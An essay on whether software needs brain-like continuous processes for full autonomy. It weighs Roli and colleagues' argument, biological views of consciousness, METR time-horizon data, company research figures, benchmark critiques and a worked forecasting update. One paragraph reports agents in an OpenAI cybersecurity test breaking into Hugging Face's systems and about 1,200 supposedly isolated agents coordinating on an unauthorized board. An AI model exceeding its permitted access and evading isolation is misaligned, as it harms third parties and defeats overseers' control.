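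Step 5 is the weak point. A short program can recognize any prime number you give it, even though nobody can list them all, because there are infinitely many. Roli and colleagues could answer that "prime" has an exact definition and "possible use of a bank payment" doesn't. But a program may not need a definition that covers every use. It could notice that payments carry text and that customers read their statements, try the one-cent payment, and keep the method if the customer calls. Like her, it would miss many other possible uses.

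In *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a short discussion on the LessWrong forum, one reader similarly argues that programs that learn don't need a list of uses and often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted. This doesn't show that such a program would improvise as well as a person, but we can test whether it would, whereas Roli and colleagues claim to know the answer in advance.

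Roli and colleagues illustrate their view with a number puzzle. Algebra gives only a complicated solution, but the puzzle becomes easy once you look at the shapes of the digits and count the closed loops. An 8 has two loops, and a 0, a 6 and a 9 have one each, so 8096 would give 5. They argue that algorithms don't switch from numbers to shapes in this way. It is easy to write a program that counts loops in a picture, but harder to think of counting them. To support their claim, they would have to show that no program could find this approach by trying many ways of looking at the puzzle, not just that algebra alone won't find the simple answer.

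They also hold that an algorithm's inputs completely determine its outputs, or at least the odds of each output, while an organism's actions come partly from its own history. Another LessWrong reader replies that a language model has a history too, in the weights it learned during training and in the text it is working on. This seems right, since two copies of a bookkeeping program that receive the same overdue invoice can respond differently if only one has a record of the customer's broken promises. But having a memory isn't the same as having a need, so the reply doesn't answer step 1.

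Step 1 is the best part of the argument. Roli and colleagues say that having a goal requires wanting something, and that wanting something requires having needs. They include bacteria, so the wanting need not be conscious. An ordinary program has nothing at stake in this sense. Its owner could make it pay for its computer time from its earnings, so that it would stop running if it did bad work. But the owner would have chosen that arrangement, and the program still wouldn't be making its own parts.

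But working autonomy doesn't require a worker to invent her main goal. The bookkeeper's employer decided that the accounts should close at the end of each month. The bookkeeper decides how to do that, such as which missing receipt to look for first, and a program could work out smaller goals like these from the same instruction. The program might do worse than she does when the main goal stops making sense. If the company sells its shops and becomes a landlord, she will ask what the monthly sales report is for, but a program might keep producing it for years. If Roli and colleagues' argument is right, software should fail unusually often in cases like this, and companies can check whether it does.

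Roli and colleagues rule out Turing machines because someone has to define their rules in advance. The same objection would apply to an analog computer whose designer had wired in its equations, so the argument doesn't depend on continuity either. They also concede that powerful AI systems with "quite impressive and general abilities" may still be possible. Such a system might be able to keep a company's books.

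### Biological views of consciousness

Other writers give biology a role in consciousness. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who co-wrote Chandaria's paper, suspects that consciousness depends on being alive and doubts that computation is enough to produce it. Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru defend what they call biological computationalism. They hold that the brain does compute, but by combining discrete impulses with continuous electrical and chemical changes in a way that makes the program inseparable from the tissue. Continuity matters in their view, as it does in Miller's theory of brain waves, but they are explaining consciousness, not the ability to work unsupervised.

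Klatzmann and Doerig divide biological views of consciousness into two types. On one type, living tissue has no special ability to process information, but only living tissue can be conscious. Anyone who holds this view accepts that a chip could in principle do the bookkeeper's work, but has to doubt some reports of experience that most of us would accept. For example, researchers have made a blind patient see simple shapes or flashes by stimulating the visual part of the brain with electrodes. The patient reported the experience, but on this view no experiment could show whether the report was true, just as none could for Klatzmann and Doerig's imagined patient with a brain chip.

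On the other type of view, consciousness depends on kinds of information processing that only living tissue can do. That could limit what software can do as well as what it can experience. Klatzmann and Doerig ask anyone who says that self-production matters for consciousness to specify which abilities it makes possible and how those abilities affect consciousness. The corresponding test for working autonomy is simpler, because the lack of an ability that the job requires will show in the software's work.

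Surveys about machine minds also tend to ask about consciousness. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. They defined digital minds as computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median estimate of the probability that digital minds are possible in principle was 90 percent, and the median estimate that anyone will ever create one was 73 percent.

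The 90 percent figure does not show expert support for fully autonomous software, because the question was about experience. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. At least one participant noted that "possible" could mean permitted by logic or by the laws of nature.

Caviola and Saad also asked how likely digital minds are to exist before AGI, which they defined as AI that matches or outperforms people at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median answer was 27.5 percent, so most participants doubted that consciousness would come first, though some may have expected the two to arrive together. Caviola and Saad note that the answers may partly reflect a belief that AGI is coming soon. Even so, few participants seem to have thought that software must become conscious before it can do most paid work.

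### Which kind of autonomy the arguments concern

Searle's argument doesn't rule out either kind of autonomy. He denies that a program understands anything, but he grants that it could answer perfectly and move a robot's limbs. He never says that an autonomous system must understand what it does. Roli and colleagues challenge working autonomy, but they haven't shown that a program can't find uses for an object beyond those it was given.

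Jaeger's account of the cell supports a firm conclusion that software on an ordinary computer lacks biological autonomy, because it doesn't make or repair the machine it runs on. Simulating an organism more accurately wouldn't change that. If this is the kind of autonomy "fully autonomous" refers to, even a perfect simulation wouldn't have it, so a proponent can reach the argument's conclusion without the second premise. The proponent also doesn't need to claim that brains are continuous and computers are digital.

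## How should a forecaster weigh the argument against what software agents now do?

AI agents are a good test of the third premise, that full autonomy requires reproducing the brain's continuous processes, because nobody built them by copying a brain. An agent combines a large language model (a neural network trained on text and then on tasks) with a program that lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. Nerve cells loosely inspired the network's units, but its weights come from training rather than from measurements of synapses, and the whole agent runs on digital chips.

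A single agent that could do the full range of a capable person's work unaided, for as long as that person could, would refute the premise. No one has built one, so a forecaster has to decide how much it matters that agents already do a growing share of that work.

### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of that growth comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

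1. Skilled professionals try each task, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An agent tries each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at tasks of each length.
4. The agent's time horizon is the length of task at which that chance is 50 percent.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the results. The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works, and agents usually finish several times faster. A long task is like repairing a complicated system in which each repair reveals another fault. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could solve them at the same time.

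A model with a two-hour horizon can also have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, before it enlarged the test, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

The first five horizons below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last comes from Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), which attributes it to the news site The Information.

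| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | about a work week |

In January, METR (2026) calculated that the horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025. For models since 2024 alone, it found a doubling time of 89 days. Faisal gives 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the newest figures.

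The recent values are much less certain than the old ones. METR can locate a horizon only if the agent fails some tasks and completes others, and by 2026 the best agents were completing some of METR's hardest tasks. The statistical range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 hours to 66. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 20 and includes much longer tasks. The work week in the last row therefore comes from a different test, but METR had to estimate how long people would need for the longer tasks.

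The estimated horizons also depend on how the data are analyzed. In March, METR (2026) described a correction that had lowered recent horizons by up to 20 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. Multiplying the horizon by the same factor may not always be equally hard, however. The statistician William Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A forecaster can trust the direction and rough pace of the trend more than any single number in the table.

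### From half the time to nearly always

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the whole measure because an employer would not keep a bookkeeper who got only half her work right. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he argues that a graph with a 50 percent bar does not address reliability at all.

The fitted curve gives a rough idea of how much the bar matters. For Claude Mythos Preview, the 80 percent horizon was about 4 hours, a quarter of 16. If *t* is the length of a task and *h* the 50 percent horizon, the simplest curve that fits both figures is

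chance of success = 1 / (1 + *t*/*h*).

With *h* at 16 hours, the curve implies that the chance reaches 99 percent only for tasks of about ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon, because measuring it would take many more short tasks, but it expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the others. Growing from ten minutes to 16 hours takes between six and seven doublings. If each doubling takes four months, demanding 99 percent reliability would delay the result by a little over two years, not prevent it.

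Errors also accumulate over long jobs. Suppose a month of bookkeeping consists of forty half-day tasks, each of which depends on the ones before. An agent that gets each task right 80 percent of the time has about one chance in 7,500 of finishing the month without a mistake. If it also notices and repairs nine in ten of its mistakes, its chance of finishing with no uncorrected mistakes is about 45 percent. A human bookkeeper relies on such repairs too. An agent's ability to work autonomously can therefore depend more on whether it recovers from errors than on how often it makes them.

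METR's tests also leave out much of what makes ordinary work hard. *Against the METR graph* lists several differences that METR acknowledges. The tasks involve no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. An agent can usually try again after failing a software test, but it can't recover a payment it has sent to a fraudster. Witkin also thinks METR timed too few people and recruited too many of them from its own circle. METR adds that agents do substantially worse when a person judges the whole piece of work than when an automatic check scores it.

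### Work that still needs people

AI companies have begun to publish figures from their own research, where the tasks come from real projects. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives the share of tasks that its agents completed on their own:

| Human time the task would take | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

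Both rates at least roughly doubled in seven months, but about two-thirds of the longer tasks still failed or needed a person. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 percent at launching them and 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026), people have to supervise the agents closely because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting.

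The writer Ramez Naam thinks such data discredit the forecasts based on METR's graph. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks, or standard tests, are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and someone who knows it well may be up to ten times faster. That can't explain the whole gap, so the untidiness of real work probably accounts for much of the rest. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. His numbers are a good reason to expect a later date, but they don't support the third premise, since software that works alone for 16 minutes already has some autonomy.

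Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development that its model Claude "leads". In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it reported that this share had risen from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent. People still supervise the work that Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Researchers used the models mainly as assistants, though METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought the speedup could be between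 1.3 and 3 times, and that Anthropic had removed most of the strongest evidence from the public version. The figures may show how useful the models are as assistants, but models can be useful and still need direction at each step.

The clearest example of the difference is a July 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, ended similarly. Two papers are a very small sample, but METR's November tests had similar results, as reported in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to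 design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Agents seem to do best where a computer can check the answer, probably because developers can then train them on millions of attempts. A computer can check right away whether a ledger balances, but it may take a year to find out whether it was wise to give a struggling customer another month to pay, and even then the answer may be unclear. This pattern doesn't follow from the difference between continuous and digital processes, because the same chip does the same kind of arithmetic when a model repairs a program and when it judges an argument. A proponent could claim that the brain's continuous processes matter specifically for judgment, but would then have to count it as evidence against the claim if agents came to judge as well as people do.

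Agents can also act without direction and still not do the job an employer wants done, such as closing the accounts. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board nobody had authorized. About 700 of them joined the attack, without needing anyone to tell them what to do next.

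### Landgrebe and Smith on benchmarks

Landgrebe and Smith argue that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a complex system such as the brain. They don't accept rising test scores as evidence against this argument, and they raise three objections to the tests in *Why machines will still not rule the world*.

One is contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes the test's questions or answers. SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, uses real problems from public software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, partly because models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith compare scores above 70 percent on this test with about 23 percent for leading models on SWE-bench Pro, which uses privately held code. They admit that the second test is also harder, so contamination explains only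 part of the drop.

Landgrebe and Smith also object to faulty tests. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. This helps their argument less than they suggest, because some of the flawed tests rejected correct solutions, which makes a model look worse than it is. The audit is a good reason to distrust the score, but not to assume that it was too high.

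Their last complaint is that developers optimize for the test. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. On Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best. METR's measure is vulnerable too. A LessWrong post, *How to game the METR plot*, points out that METR drew most of its tasks lasting between one minute and 16 hours from a collection with published descriptions. Many of the longer ones resembled cybersecurity contests, so a company could lengthen its model's horizon by training on such contests. METR keeps some tasks private and has people review suspicious successes, which guards against cheating but not against training on similar tasks.

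Landgrebe and Smith write that it would be a mistake to treat the flaws in benchmarks as support for their claim of impossibility, because a bad test of an ability doesn't show that the ability is missing. They also acknowledge that models keep improving on tests designed to resist contamination, though more modestly.

They do, however, predict that machines will fail if testers keep replacing the tasks with new ones that no developer can train on, because machines won't cope with sequences absent from their training material. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes fairly close to these conditions. Players must work out the rules of unfamiliar game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the test came out in March 2026, the best AI score on the unpublished environments was about 0.5 percent. By September, as the foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on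 ARC-AGI-3*, that model scored 62.7 percent with the standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing what the model keeps in view.

Astra had never seen the test environments, so it can't have reached those scores just by recalling answers. It may have practiced on similar games, though, so the result doesn't show that it can handle any new situation. The research tasks at OpenAI are also partial evidence against memorization, since new problems from current work can't already be in the training data. But OpenAI estimates those success rates itself, and the rate for the longer tasks is only 35 percent. Tests with unseen tasks are therefore good evidence against memorization, but they do less to resolve Landgrebe and Smith's larger doubt about whether a machine would stay reliable through years of changing conditions.

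### Where should progress stop?

Agents' time horizon has grown from 30 seconds to roughly 40 hours in about four years, a factor of nearly 5,000. Even if the latest figure is ten times too high, agents have become much more autonomous while still running on digital hardware and without copying a brain. Software therefore does not need continuous processes to work alone for an hour.

Few proponents said that, however. The third premise concerns full autonomy, and its defenders don't specify a task length, an error rate or a kind of work at which digital machines must stop improving. An agent could therefore work alone for a day, a month or ten years without contradicting the premise, as long as it falls short somewhere. Landgrebe and Smith's prediction about unseen tasks is more useful because results can count against it.

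Forecasters who simply extend the trend can also be wrong, but they can find out by how much. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would pass 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecasts for software already felt much too conservative.

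The trend doesn't show that full autonomy will follow. Engineers can make airplanes faster for fifty years and then find that more speed isn't worth the fuel. Training may keep working on problems with checkable answers and stall on the rest, or companies may run out of money for ever larger models. METR saw no major obstacle at Anthropic over the next twelve months, but it said it wasn't confident, and twelve months is a short time. Even a time horizon of a year would mean success at only half of a certain class of tasks.

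### A worked update

A forecaster who can neither prove nor refute the argument can still give it a probability. Suppose he is estimating the chance that digital software will be fully autonomous by some date, and he would say 50 percent if he were sure no barrier existed. He gives the argument a 10 percent chance of being sound, perhaps by giving the second premise a 20 percent chance of being true and the third a 50 percent chance if the second is true.

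The forecaster then has to estimate how likely the progress of recent years would have been with and without a barrier. Suppose he puts it at 30 percent if there is a barrier and 60 percent if there isn't. Out of 1,000 imaginary worlds, 100 have a barrier, and agents progress as they have in ours in 30 of them. The other 900 have no barrier, and agents make the same progress in 540 of them. Our world is one of these 570, so the chance that it has a barrier is 30/570, or about 5 percent. Since a barrier would make the forecast zero, his overall forecast is 95 percent of the 50 percent he would give if there were no barrier, or about 47 percent.

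Other inputs give other answers:

| Belief in a barrier before | Chance of this progress with a barrier | Chance without one | Belief in a barrier after | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 60% | 5% | 47% |
| 10% | 60% | 60% | 10% | 45% |
| 10% | 6% | 60% | 1% | 49% |
| 50% | 30% | 60% | 33% | 33% |
| 90% | 30% | 60% | 82% | 9% |

The forecaster's starting belief matters most here. Someone who starts at 10 percent ends up between 45 and 49 percent however he judges recent progress, so he needn't spend long on the middle columns. Someone who starts at 90 percent will still expect failure after seeing what agents do now, and the way to change his mind is to examine his reasons for believing the premises.

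The second row applies to a proponent who says the barrier lies somewhere beyond anything agents have done so far. Progress then can't count against the barrier, because the proponent expected the same progress as everyone else. For the same reason, the barrier doesn't help a forecaster predict what agents will do next year.

The results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra belong to one trend, so a forecaster who had seen the first two should have partly expected the third. If he halved the odds of a barrier for each result, going from 10 percent to just over 1 percent, he would be counting some of the same evidence more than once. The 50 percent he started from also has to be his forecast after seeing the agents' record, or he would leave out what that record suggests about the date.

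The zero applies only to a barrier in principle, and only to digital software. A hybrid machine might get past the barrier, so a forecast about machines in general should fall by less. Practical obstacles such as cost, poor training data or weak judgment make success less likely without ruling it out, and they can easily lower the forecast more. Suppose the forecaster keeps his 5 percent for a barrier and gives another 30 percent to serious practical obstacles, which would reduce his forecast from 50 percent to 20. His overall forecast then drops from 47 percent to about 38, a fall of nine points, compared with three for the analog-digital argument.

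### What experts expect

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts about AGI in April and May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, was 2047.

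Someone who held both of the experts' median estimates would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40 percent. An autonomous bookkeeper would have to be good at only one occupation instead of all of them, so that figure is not a forecast for one. In another 2026 report, the institute says recent test results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

A person can expect AGI to arrive late, or never, without believing that it is impossible. Governments might forbid it, investors might lose interest, or research might go slowly. Caviola and Saad's participants made the same distinction about digital minds, which they generally thought were more likely to be possible than to ever exist. If an expert gives AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100, the remaining 20 percent has to cover both the chance that it is impossible for any reason and the chance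 that it is possible but people don't build it by then.
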